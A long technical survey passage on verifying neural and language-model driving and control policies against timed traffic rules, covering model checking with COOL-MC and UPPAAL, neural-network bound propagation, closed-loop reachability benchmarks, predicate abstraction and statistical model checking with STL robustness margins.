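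The tests covered five small open language models with at most about 7 billion parameters. One task was to cross a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid with holes, on which the agent often slips sideways. A conventionally trained network had an 18% probability of falling into the water, compared with 96 to 98% for four of the language models. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in. But its chain had only four states, and even the shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares, so it never reached the goal either. As with the vehicle that never enters a junction, the safety property held because the agent did not carry out its task.

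These scores don't indicate how well the models of late 2026 would do. Computing time is a more lasting problem, because the method needs a reply for every reachable state. Building and checking a chain of 17 states with DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which reasons at length before it answers, took 15,276 seconds, or about 15 minutes per state. On a stock-trading task, it exceeded the five-hour limit. The largest chain completed with any of the models had 691 states and took 11 minutes. In the bridge study, by comparison, COOL-MC handled roughly 500 states per second with an ordinary policy network.

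### Sampled and dense time

COOL-MC expresses time bounds in steps, so "within 5 seconds" becomes "within 10 steps" if each step lasts half a second. The policy also decides only once per step. Whether the junction policy obeys the rule "wait at least 2 units" depends on when it makes those decisions. The table assumes an empty crossing, so p = 0.

| Decisions | Last decision to wait | First decision to enter | Two-unit rule |
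|---|---|---|---|
| Every 0.5 units, counted from the stop | x = 1.5 (result −0.3) | x = 2.0 (result 0.2) | kept |
| Every 0.1 units, counted from the stop | x = 1.8 (result 0) | x = 1.9 (result 0.1) | broken |
| Every 0.5 units, the first 0.2 after the stop | x = 1.7 (result −0.1) | x = 2.2 (result 0.4) | kept |
| Every 0.5 units, the first 0.4 after the stop | x = 1.4 (result −0.4) | x = 1.9 (result 0.1) | broken |

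The policy breaks the rule whenever a decision falls between x = 1.8 and x = 2.0. With decisions every 0.5 units, this happens if the first one comes between 0.3 and 0.5 units after the stop. If the vehicle stops at a random moment in the cycle, the policy breaks the rule 40% of the time. With decisions less than 0.2 units apart, the policy always breaks the rule. None of these violations appear in the finite model with half-unit steps, because there the vehicle always stops exactly when a decision is due.

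Events in a dense-time model, such as a timed automaton, can happen at any moment, whereas a sampled-time model allows them only at multiples of a fixed period. Real systems combine the two. In *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) define a system whose environment changes continuously while its controller reads the state once per control period and holds its action until the next reading. They warn that modelling the environment in discrete steps instead of continuous time weakens the guarantee for the real system.

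Shorter steps bring the model closer to dense time but make it larger. While V is waiting, the junction model has at most 130 states with half-unit steps and 2,520 with steps of a tenth. A second pedestrian raises these limits to 1,300 and 105,840. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes a similar conflict for neural controllers in general. Deciding more often usually improves control but makes verification harder, and no earlier method could verify a network that acts continuously.

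A timed automaton can represent a sampled policy in dense time if V has a second clock, d, that measures the time since the last decision. The invariant d ≤ 0.5 on Stopped and the guard d = 0.5 on its outgoing edges force a decision every half unit, and each decision resets d. The junction policy is simple enough to write as a guard that lets V enter if x > 1.8 and the crossing is free, or if x > 5.8. If V also resets d when it stops, every entry happens at x ≥ 2. If d instead keeps cycling from before the stop, a single zone covers all possible values of d at the moment V stops, and the checker finds the entries with x < 2.

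Some timed rules also need an automaton that tracks the formula, as an observer does in UPPAAL. Marzari and colleagues point out that combining this automaton with the policy's induced model can make the result exponentially larger, which makes long or detailed scenarios infeasible to check.

### Decision trees as checkable policies

A decision tree can be rewritten as a guard, which is rarely possible for a trained network. The tree applies a series of tests, such as whether x is greater than 1.8, and ends in leaves that each specify an action. Each leaf therefore corresponds to a region of states, described by bounds on individual variables, in which the policy always takes the same action. A model checker can treat those bounds like any other guard.

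If p is always 0 or 1, the junction policy needs a tree with only three tests. The first checks whether someone is on the crossing. If so, the next checks whether x exceeds 5.8, and if not, whether x exceeds 1.8. If p can also take values in between, the boundary x = 4p + 1.8 is a sloping line, and a tree that tests one variable at a time can only approximate it with a staircase.

UPPAAL's own learning engine produces policies of this kind, called strategies. The user models a timed game, a network of timed automata in which the agent controls some edges and the environment controls the rest. The engine simulates many runs, divides the states into regions, and estimates the value of each action in each region. According to *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), the result is one tree per action, and the agent takes the action whose tree gives the highest value.

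They also convert these trees into a single one. Their program sorts the leaves of all the trees from the highest value to the lowest and gives each region the action of the first leaf that covers it. The combined tree makes exactly the same decisions as the originals.

Researchers have been interested in trees for this reason for some time. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) proposed learning tree policies that a program can verify efficiently, and tested the idea on a simplified game of Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart. The check of the pole controller relied on several approximations. A recent method, *VESPA* (2026), starts with a box of possible states. The tree's questions cut the box into pieces with one action each. The program moves each piece forward by one step, tests whether it overlaps an unsafe region, and repeats this for a fixed number of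 steps. The cuts are exact for boxes. But VESPA assumes that each action has a single fixed outcome, so it can't represent a pedestrian who may or may not step out.

Schilling and colleagues proved that verifying a tree policy is undecidable even for systems with the simplest continuous behaviour, and PSPACE-complete if the property covers only a limited time. The junction model isn't an undecidable case because each of its variables is either a clock or takes finitely many values, so adding a tree's bounds as guards gives another ordinary timed automaton. This isn't true of a model that includes speed and steering.

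### CommonUppRoad

Gu and colleagues applied UPPAAL's strategies to driving by connecting the tool to CommonRoad, an open collection of traffic scenarios. Their program translates a scenario's roads, obstacles and goal into a timed game. The vehicle chooses an action at fixed intervals, and two functions test whether it has hit something or left the road.

The study compared two ways of finding a strategy. The exhaustive method searches all reachable states and returns every action that is safe in each of them, including pointless ones such as waiting far too long. If no safe strategy exists, the search proves it. The learning method relies on simulated runs and guarantees nothing, so UPPAAL has to check the learned strategy afterwards. One query checks that the vehicle never crashes or leaves the road, and another checks that it always reaches the goal. If either check fails, the program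 repeats the learning with more runs.

Gu and colleagues first tried ten scenarios with a limit of ten time units and the goal close to the start. UPPAAL found a safe strategy for each in 0.05 to 29 seconds. The slowest was the only scenario with other vehicles moving nearby. Learning a good strategy among the safe actions took a further 1 to 25 seconds.

They then increased the time limit in one scenario, and the time for the exhaustive search grew exponentially while the time for learning grew linearly. This comparison favours learning because it counts only the last round, whose strategy passed the checks. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that learning can take longer than the exhaustive search when all the failed rounds are included. Learning has the clearest advantage when a model is too large to search for a safe strategy, although checking a learned strategy exhaustively also becomes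 harder as the model grows.

UPPAAL can also call external code, and Gu and colleagues mention using this to link a different learning algorithm. In principle, a model could call a neural network in the same way, but the network needs a definite value for x, whereas a symbolic state contains a zone of values. A modeller could instead count decisions in an integer variable and pass that count to the network. If the decisions start at the stop, the count determines x exactly. If they don't, x also depends on the offset, and the call would have to pass just one of the possible values.

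### Where a finite model falls short

Most real policies receive continuous measurements, but a finite model covers only selected values. The sepsis model groups the records of about 17,000 patients into 716 conditions, and the network receives the average measurements of each group. The check does not cover a patient whose values lie between two averages. At the junction, a half-hidden pedestrian might get a score of p = 0.3, and V would then enter at the first decision after x = 3.0. A model with only p = 0 and p = 1 never runs the policy on that input. A finer grid of values helps but multiplies the number of states. The alternative is to calculate bounds on the network's output for a whole range of inputs.

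Some methods keep the states continuous from the start. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) checks whether the probability of a failure within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold from every starting state. But it leaves out perception errors, so it would also miss the case of the half-hidden pedestrian.

COOL-MC handles only memoryless policies, so it cannot check a network that remembers earlier observations or a language model that keeps a conversation history. Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state, as the junction model does with the waiting time x. But each added item multiplies the number of states, and a network's internal memory is a long list of continuous values that may never repeat exactly.

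If the policy takes camera images, the procedure needs an image for every state. But one state of the junction corresponds to many possible images, which differ in weather, light and people's clothing, and the network may choose different actions for them. If the procedure generates only one image per state, it checks the policy only on those images.

The model may also omit something that the policy reacts to. Suppose V's network has learned to go when the car behind it moves closer, but the junction model contains no car behind. The modeller must fix a value for that input, and the verdict then holds only for that value. COOL-MC offers a partial remedy. The user groups the possible values of an input, and in each state the tool allows every action that the policy would choose for any value in the group. Storm then computes the best and worst results over all those choices. Gross et al.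 (2022) used this for a taxi with an imprecise fuel gauge. In the junction example, the worst case would include the early departure, provided the modeller knows the network has this input and covers its full range.

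## Bounding a neural network over sets of states

A detector might give a half-hidden pedestrian any score between 0 and 1. A program can pass this whole range through the network and calculate limits on the output. The limits hold for every score in the range, and so for infinitely many observations.

### Bounds on a single decision

The junction policy computes x − 4p − 1.8 and enters if the result is positive, where x is the time since the vehicle V stopped and p is the pedestrian detector's score. Suppose x is between 0 and 5, and p is at least 0.9 whenever someone is on the crossing. Then the highest possible result with someone on the crossing is −0.4, at x = 5 and p = 0.9, so V never enters in front of a pedestrian.

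If p is only known to be at least 0.7, the result can reach 0.4, so V may enter. The proof therefore assumes that the detector gives every pedestrian a score of at least 0.8, and someone has to show this separately. The proof also depends on the limit for x, because at x = 6, V enters even if p = 1.

Marzari and colleagues describe such step-wise checks with a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the network passes if "forward" never gets the highest score for any sensor reading within the expected noise. The input set is easy to write down for x and p but much harder for camera images, because no simple list of bounds describes every image with a pedestrian in it.

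The junction policy is so simple that its worst case is visible from the formula. A network with even one hidden neuron shows how the general methods work. Let

h = max(0, 2x − 4p), output = h − x − 1.8

The function max(0, ·) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is common in neural networks. This network makes the same decisions as the junction policy because the two formulas agree when 2x − 4p is positive, and both give a negative result otherwise.

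**Interval arithmetic** passes ranges through the network one operation at a time. For x from 0 to 5 and p from 0.9 to 1, 2x − 4p lies between −4 and 6.4, so h lies between 0 and 6.4. This gives an upper bound on the output of 6.4 − 0 − 1.8 = 4.6, which is a false alarm because the true maximum is −0.4. The bound is too high because the calculation uses x = 5 to get the largest h but x = 0 in the subtraction, although x must have the same value in both places.

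**Linear relaxation** keeps track of this dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines. Between −4 and 6.4, h never rises above the line that joins its values at the two ends, which is (6.4/10.4)(2x − 4p + 4). Putting this line in place of h gives

output ≤ 0.231x − 2.462p + 0.662

The variable x now appears only once, so it cannot take two values. The maximum of the right-hand side is −0.4, which proves the rule. The bound is exact here because the worst case falls at an end of the line. In larger networks the lines usually leave a gap at many neurons, and the gaps add up.

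**Constraint solving** searches for an input that breaks the rule. Each ReLU creates two cases. If h = 0, the output is −x − 1.8, which is never positive. Otherwise, the output is positive only if x > 4p + 1.8. Since 4p + 1.8 is at least 5.4, x would have to be outside its range, so no violation exists. If p could be as low as 0.7, the solver would return a counterexample, such as x = 5 and p = 0.7. The method is exact, but n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, and the general problem is NP-hard.

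When a bound is too loose to show whether the rule holds, the program can split the input range and try again. In the example, it can repeatedly halve the piece of x's range where the proof still fails. Four splits give five pieces, with boundaries at 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and 4.6875. Interval arithmetic bounds the output by −0.4 on the first four pieces and by −0.09 on the last, so it now proves the rule too. With many inputs, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

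Modern tools combine relaxation with splitting. In the tests that Marzari and colleagues report, methods that propagate bounds consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew. Exact solvers remain useful for debugging because they produce a specific input on which the policy fails.

A program can also calculate the whole set of inputs that lead to an unsafe action. For the junction policy with p ≥ 0.7, this set is a small triangle near x = 5 and p = 0.7 that covers 1.3% of the input box. Finding the exact set is slow for real networks. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task in the survey, the exact computation took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method called PREMAP found 90.8% of the set in 12.8 seconds.

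### From one decision to many

A step-wise check covers inputs without testing whether the vehicle can ever reach them. Suppose the junction policy decides every half unit and the detector guarantees only p ≥ 0.7. The check then reports a possible violation at x = 5. This violation can occur in the original model because a pedestrian who steps out at x = 1.5 may still be on the crossing at x = 5. But if crossings took at most 2 units and pedestrians left a gap of at least 1 unit between them, V would always have entered by x = 4.5, so the violation could never happen. The check would still report it because the policy would be the same.

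A multi-step check includes the surroundings. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual procedure as two alternating steps:

1. Take the set of states that the system may be in when a decision is due, and bound the network's output over that set.
2. Hold the output within those bounds until the next decision, and calculate every state that the system can reach in the meantime.

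The program repeats these steps up to a chosen time limit and tests whether any set overlaps an unsafe region. If the network chooses among separate actions, such as waiting and entering, a set may contain states that lead to different choices. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) therefore divides the states into cells and uses a solver to check, for each cell and action, whether the network can choose that action in at least one state in the cell. The analysis has to follow every action that the solver can't rule out.

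Most tools work forwards from the starting states. Working backwards from a collision would focus the analysis on the states that can lead to one, but *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) explains that a backward pass through a neural network is particularly hard to compute.

The bounds tend to get looser as the time limit increases, because each step starts from a set that is already too large. Suppose a controller removes half of the vehicle's speed error at every step, and the error starts between −1 and 1 metre per second. The new error is the old error minus the correction. Interval arithmetic treats the old error and the correction as independent, so it subtracts a range of ±0.5 from a range of ±1 and gets ±1.5. The calculated range grows by half at every step, so after ten steps the bound is ±57.7 metres per second, although the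 true error is at most 0.001.

Reachability tools therefore store sets in forms that keep the links between variables. A Taylor model, for example, expresses each variable as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small error range. The analysis still loses links at the network's nonlinear functions, and the usual remedy is to split the starting set and analyse each part separately.

### How far closed-loop tools get

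*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four reachability tools on 12 systems with neural controllers. The table gives computing times in seconds for three of the tools. A dash means the tool produced no proof for the full task.

| Task | Hidden layers | Requirement | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 neurons | Keep a safe distance for 5 s | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
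| Robot navigation, robust training | 2 × 64 | Avoid an obstacle for 6 s and be at the goal at 6 s | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 2 × 64 | The same | 30 | 412 | 135 | – |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | Settle near a set height within 5 s | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | Obey a distance-dependent speed limit for 40 s | 40 | – | – | – |

The cruise-control task is the closest to a traffic rule. The car is following another at about 108 kilometres per hour when the leader suddenly brakes. The required distance in metres is 10 plus 1.4 times the speed in metres per second. At the starting speed this is 52 metres, close to the 54 metres given by the German rule of thumb. The initial gap is between 79 and 100 metres. All four tools proved that the car keeps the required distance for 5 seconds.

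The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but training one of them on sets of states instead of single points made it far easier to verify. CORA verified that controller in 2.3 seconds. The standard one took almost seven minutes because CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly.

In the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA calculated "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which isn't a straight-line bound. Balancing a pole on a cart, another task, requires a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 decisions in 10 seconds. Only CORA verified it, and only with each side of the starting set cut to 40% of its original length.

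How often a controller acts can also change the verdict. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously and found a run that violates the same requirement. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues handle continuous action by replacing the network with a piecewise linear model and adding noise to cover the difference between the two.

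The choices of other agents also make verification difficult. In the aircraft task, a pilot who receives an advisory may respond with any of up to three accelerations, and the requirement must hold for every response. The tools checked only two strategies, one in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and one in which the pilot chooses, at each step, the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. For one starting climb rate, the aircraft stayed safe under the first strategy but not under the second. A pedestrian who may step out at any moment presents the same problem.

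All these proofs also hold only up to a time limit. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that, without a time limit, it is undecidable whether a system with a ReLU controller can reach a given set of states, even if the environment is trivial and the network has only three inputs and outputs.

Proofs for unlimited time are still possible in some cases. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) first proves that the physical system stays safe forever if every action meets a certain condition, then checks whether each action the network can choose meets it. The proof requires a suitable condition and a model of the physics, but the solver never has to analyze a sequence of the network's decisions.

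Such proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses this gap. Rounding can affect even the junction policy. At x = 1.8 on an empty road, the policy's exact result is 0, so V waits. But a program that reaches 1.8 by adding 0.1 eighteen times in standard double precision gets a number slightly above 1.8, so V enters.

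### Building a finite transition system from the network

Reachability analysis produces a series of sets, but a model checker needs a finite graph of states and transitions. Predicate abstraction builds one by grouping states by yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, such as "x is below 1.9". States that satisfy exactly the same predicates form one abstract state. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) applies this to the part of the state space that is reachable under a neural policy.

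Their method adds a transition from one abstract state to another if a solver finds a concrete state in the first where the policy chooses an action that can lead to the second. Each solver call involves only one decision, so it needs only one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking needs a copy for every step of the run.

The resulting graph contains every behaviour of the real system and possibly some extra ones. If it has no path to an unsafe state, the policy is safe for any length of time. If it has such a path, the program tests whether the path is real:

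1. It looks for a concrete run with the same sequence of actions. If the environment model doesn't allow one, the program adds predicates that rule the path out.
2. If a run exists, the program evaluates the policy in each of its states. If the policy always chooses the required action, the run is a genuine counterexample.
3. If the policy chooses differently somewhere, the program adds predicates that separate this state from the one the solver found, and rebuilds the graph.

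One example is the rule that V must wait at least 2 units. Suppose the road is empty, x is stored in tenths, and V decides every half unit from the moment it stops. The first graph has one abstract state for waiting. The solver finds that the policy would enter too early at x = 1.9, so the graph contains a path to a violation. But V starts at x = 0, where the policy waits, so the program adds the predicate "x is below 1.9".

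Further rounds trace this boundary back through the earlier decisions, at 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4, and add similar boundaries at 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The graph then separates the values that V passes through from the values in between, and the path to a violation disappears. If the first decision came 0.4 units after the stop instead, the early entry at x = 1.9 would be real, and the program would report it.

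This approach comes closest to restoring what model checking needs, because it derives a finite transition system from the network itself. Unlike COOL-MC, it doesn't have to visit states one at a time. But *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that it needs the network's weights and a formal model of the surroundings. Using too few predicates makes each solver call cover a large region and take a long time, while using too many makes the number of abstract states explode.

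Vinzent and colleagues compared their tool with nuXmv, the checker that König and colleagues used on a behaviour planner, after translating the networks into nuXmv's input language. nuXmv sometimes found unsafe runs faster, but only their predicate method proved any policy safe.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) presents a newer version that calculates bounds on the probability of failure. The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons and solved planning problems such as stacking blocks. The tool completed 16 of 32 cases within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. For one block-stacking policy with 64 neurons per layer, it bounded the worst-case probability of failure between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. Standard probabilistic model checkers, given the network as part of the model, together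 solved only one case.

The method in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead groups continuous states into polyhedra. For policies that choose actions at random, it bounds the probability of each action within a group.

### Adding clocks and timed formulas

A clock is an easy variable to propagate. It increases by the length of each step and returns to zero at a reset. Many requirements don't even need one, because their time limits count from the start of the run. The robot-navigation requirement, for instance, is a timed formula:

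□[0,6] ¬obstacle ∧ ♦[6,6] goal

The tool compares the reachable set with the obstacle throughout the 6 seconds and with the goal at the end. Closed-loop tools have therefore verified timed formulas, but the competition's time limits are all of this simple kind.

Traffic rules often start a clock at an event. For the rule "enter within 6 units of stopping", the vehicle may stop at different times in different runs within one reachable set. The analysis must therefore track the observer automaton's clock z as an additional variable and its current location as a discrete state. If the vehicle has stopped in only some of the states in a set, the program must split the set and continue with both parts.

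Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) turn an STL formula into a ReLU network, so they don't need a separate automaton. STL's robustness margin consists largely of minimums and maximums, and a ReLU can compute both. For example, min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). If the model of the surroundings is also a ReLU network, the policy, surroundings and formula form one large network that maps the starting state to the margin. A step-wise tool can then try to prove that the margin is always positive. Each additional decision makes the network deeper.

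Current tools for predicate abstraction accept only integer variables with fixed limits, so a clock must count whole units, such as tenths of a second. Real-valued clocks would require continuous variables, which Vinzent and colleagues leave to future work.

Another option is to keep the clocks in UPPAAL and bound only the vehicle's motion. In *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models*, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues calculate how far a vehicle can stray from its planned path and surround the path with a safety zone of that width. They can then check a simpler discrete-time model, in which UPPAAL calls the collision-avoidance program as a black box. They found bugs in one program, which was a conventional algorithm rather than a neural network, and proved that an improved version had none. *Validation of Neural Network-Based Controllers in Closed Loop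 Systems with UPPAAL SMC* connects UPPAAL to neural networks, but its results are statistical.

### The gap to a full traffic rule

None of these methods has verified a complete traffic rule for a neural policy in closed loop. The cruise-control proof covers one leading car, one braking command and 5 seconds. The German safe-distance rule also has an exception for vehicles that cut in, and verifying it would require a model in which other cars can change lanes and a clock starts when they do. Verifying a stop-sign rule would require a model in which pedestrians can step out at any time, a record of whether the vehicle has stopped, and a proof that covers waits of any length. Individual methods provide some of these features, but none combines them all with continuous motion and real-valued clocks.

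Most available tools don't attempt closed-loop analysis. In the survey by Marzari and colleagues, only three of the entries compared are multi-step, and the only one based on temporal logic gives probabilistic guarantees. They also report a lack of standard multi-step benchmarks. The ARCH competition has supplied closed-loop tasks for eight years, but its requirements are still written in plain text, without a common format for timed formulas.

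The networks in the competition are also small, with no more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. A driving policy that processes camera images has many thousands of inputs. If the policy also remembers earlier observations, a tool has to bound its internal memory as well, and Marzari and colleagues warn that the bounds may include memory contents that no actual drive could produce. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are even harder to verify, because many verification tools assume that a network is piecewise linear and the attention mechanism is not.

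## Judging a policy from its observed runs

Some policies are too large to bound, and a supplier may refuse to share a network's weights. Anyone who can run the policy in a simulator can still record what the vehicle does and test the traffic rule on each recording. This evidence is statistical and covers only situations like those in the recorded runs.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system violates a property. The checker generates random runs, evaluates the property on each, and calculates a confidence interval for the estimate (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*). It never stores the state space, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of states.

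To test the rule "enter within 6 units of stopping", the tester lets the policy drive the vehicle V through many simulated approaches and measures the time between stopping and entering. If V is still waiting after 6 units, it has broken the rule and the tester can end the run. No finite run can show that V has broken a rule like "V eventually enters", which has no time limit, because V could still enter after the run ends.

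Even if every run is clean, the violation probability p may be above zero. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The tester chooses a small error probability δ, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence, and solves for the p at which N clean runs would be just that unlikely:

(1 − p)ᴺ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/N)

If the true probability were any higher, the runs would have contained a violation with a probability of more than 95%. For 100 clean runs the bound is 1 − 0.05^0.01, or 2.95%. Tighter bounds need many more runs:

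| Upper bound on the violation probability | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A policy with a few violations can also pass, but it needs more runs. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests policies as black boxes. It calculates how many runs are needed to show with 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. The number is 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred.

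The main weakness of judging a policy from its observed runs is that they can miss rare faults. Suppose the junction policy fails to wait for slow pedestrians, who appear in one approach out of 1,000. Then 100 runs have a 90% chance of missing the fault, and 1,000 runs still have a 37% chance of missing it.

### Where the scenarios come from

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the journeys it is meant to cover. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each run and draw a new starting state and new noise. A hundred stops recorded at one junction on one quiet afternoon would not meet the bound's assumptions, because they share traffic and weather. If the simulated pedestrians, like those of Alves and colleagues, never step out late, a million clean runs provide no evidence about pedestrians who do.

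A small change in the distribution can reverse the verdict. GS and colleagues tested 12 policies on three simulated robot tasks, with 10,000 runs per setting. A run failed if the robot missed its goal or exceeded its safety budget, so a robot could not pass by doing nothing. Without noise, only two policies stayed within the 5% failure limit. One of them, on a navigation task, failed in 2.9% of runs. With random sensor errors scaled to 5% of each reading's range, it failed in 25%. With errors of the same relative size in its actions instead, it failed in 3.0%.

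Each additional rule tested on the same runs adds another chance of a false pass. D'Argenio and colleagues divide the error probability among the properties. With three rules and 95% confidence overall, each rule gets a third of the 5%, and the bound after 100 clean runs rises from 2.95% to 4.0%. If no run breaks any of the rules, the tester can avoid this increase by joining the rules with "and" and testing a single formula.

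The tester must also decide in advance when to stop. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs only while the early results look promising, but their bound is for a fixed number of runs. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 9.9% chance of completing 45 runs without a failure. If the tester extends the test to 77 runs after a single failure, and accepts the policy if there isn't a second, the chance of a false pass rises to 14.5%. D'Argenio and colleagues test in batches and give each new batch a fixed share of the remaining error probability, a scheme that would also work here.

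### Deep statistical model checking and its successors

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) applied the method to neural policies in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*. Their checker simulates a Markov decision process and calls the network whenever the vehicle has a choice of actions, so it samples runs of the induced model without building that model.

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) give the fullest results in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*. They used Racetrack, a game in which a vehicle on a grid must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step a neural network picks one of nine accelerations, which has a 20% chance of having no effect, as on a slippery road. They estimated the crash probability separately for every starting cell, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. It was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest of the three maps but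 exceeded 0.5 on large parts of the other two.

These maps showed faults that were not visible in the training statistics. On one track, 20,000 extra training episodes slightly raised the average reward but left an area near the start from which the vehicle reached the goal less than 25% of the time. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line never learned one of the two routes.

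The largest model had almost 150 million states, far more than the COOL-MC chain that Storm failed to check. The number of runs per starting cell hardly grew with the size of the map. Covering every cell still took a lot of computation, and the scaling study used 158,377 processing hours. The precision of 0.01 is also too coarse for rare events, because it can't distinguish a policy that crashes once in 200 runs from one that crashes once in 10,000.

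Racetrack has no other traffic, no sensor errors and no traffic rules. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* points out that the method also needs an executable formal model of the task. GS and colleagues' tests need only a simulator and a way to send observations to the policy and receive its actions.

A second successor uses the failures for training. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) train a network by evolutionary search and then test it on random scenarios. Each scenario in which it fails joins the training set, and the search resumes. Training ends when a test shows, at 99% confidence, that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. This certificate allows a simulated humanoid robot to fall in up to one run in 100, although they write that their policy guarantees it never falls. Of the 25 published policies they also tested, for four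 simulated robots, only 6 passed the safety check.

### Measuring the margin

A yes-or-no verdict treats a car that is slightly over the speed limit like one that is far over it. STL's robustness margin, which is negative for a violation, tells them apart. For longer formulas, a program calculates it from the inside outwards:

| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| v ≤ c | c − v(t) |
| v ≥ c | v(t) − c |
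| ¬φ | minus the margin of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| □[a,b] φ | the smallest margin of φ from t + a to t + b |
| ♦[a,b] φ | the largest margin of φ from t + a to t + b |

"Always" takes the smallest margin because a single bad moment breaks the rule. "Eventually" takes the largest because a single good moment is enough.

Suppose a car must stand still for 2 seconds at a stop sign, with the German threshold of 0.1 metres per second. The formula is ♦[0,6] □[0,2] (v ≤ 0.1), and the car's speed is recorded once a second for 8 seconds:

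| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed v (m/s) | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Margin of v ≤ 0.1 | −8.9 | −5.9 | −2.9 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −4.9 | −7.9 |
| Margin of □[0,2] (v ≤ 0.1) | −8.9 | −5.9 | −2.9 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −4.9 | −7.9 | | |

Each entry in the last row is the smallest of three consecutive margins. The largest entry is −0.3, at 3 seconds, so the car broke the rule by 0.3 metres per second. It did stop at 4 seconds, so the weaker formula ♦[0,8] (v ≤ 0.1) has a margin of 0.1.

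Margins can guide a search for violations. Manganaris and colleagues call this falsification and describe methods that use optimisation or reinforcement learning to find a run that breaks the formula. Such a search may find the slow pedestrian much sooner than random testing would. But its runs aren't random draws, so the tester can't use them in the zero-failure bound.

Margins in different units, such as 0.3 metres per second and 0.3 metres, are hard to compare. Averages are also hard to turn into guarantees if the possible values vary widely. In one setting, GS and colleagues measured an average reward of 21.7 over 10,000 runs but could guarantee an average of only −278, because their bound allowed for rewards spanning a range of 20,000.

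### ROVER

Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) use these margins in *ROVER*, a procedure for certifying robots whose software the regulator can't inspect. The regulator writes the rules in STL, collects runs, and calculates the share of runs that satisfy each rule, the average margin, the worst margin, and the average margin of the failed runs. The regulator can also weight the rules by importance. The regulator recommends improving the policy if violations are frequent or severe, and studying the edge cases if the worst violation is far worse than the average one. The designer, who has access to the policy, then changes the reward and retrains the policy.

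They tried one round of this on the racing game *Mario Kart* and on a small wheeled robot that drives past obstacles to a goal. In the game, they recorded 100 runs and then raised the penalties for speeding and leaving the track.

| Setting | Rule | Runs that satisfy it, before and after | Worst margin, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Stay below 90 km/h | 30%, 83% | −12, −10 |
| Game | Return to the track within 60 steps of leaving it | 8%, 99% | −19, −19 |
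| Game | After starting a sharp turn, don't accelerate until it levels out | 87%, 95% | −2.14, −2.14 |
| Robot | After turning sharply, turn gently again within 50 steps | 9%, 36% | −0.03, −0.03 |
| Robot | Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18%, 54% | −1.66, −0.88 |
| Robot | Move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45%, 67% | −0.23, −0.22 |

Sakano and colleagues report that satisfaction rose by 43.8% on average, but the average rise calculated from the table is 39.5 percentage points. The difference comes from the robot's turning rule, for which the gain is given as 53 points in one caption but 27 in the results.

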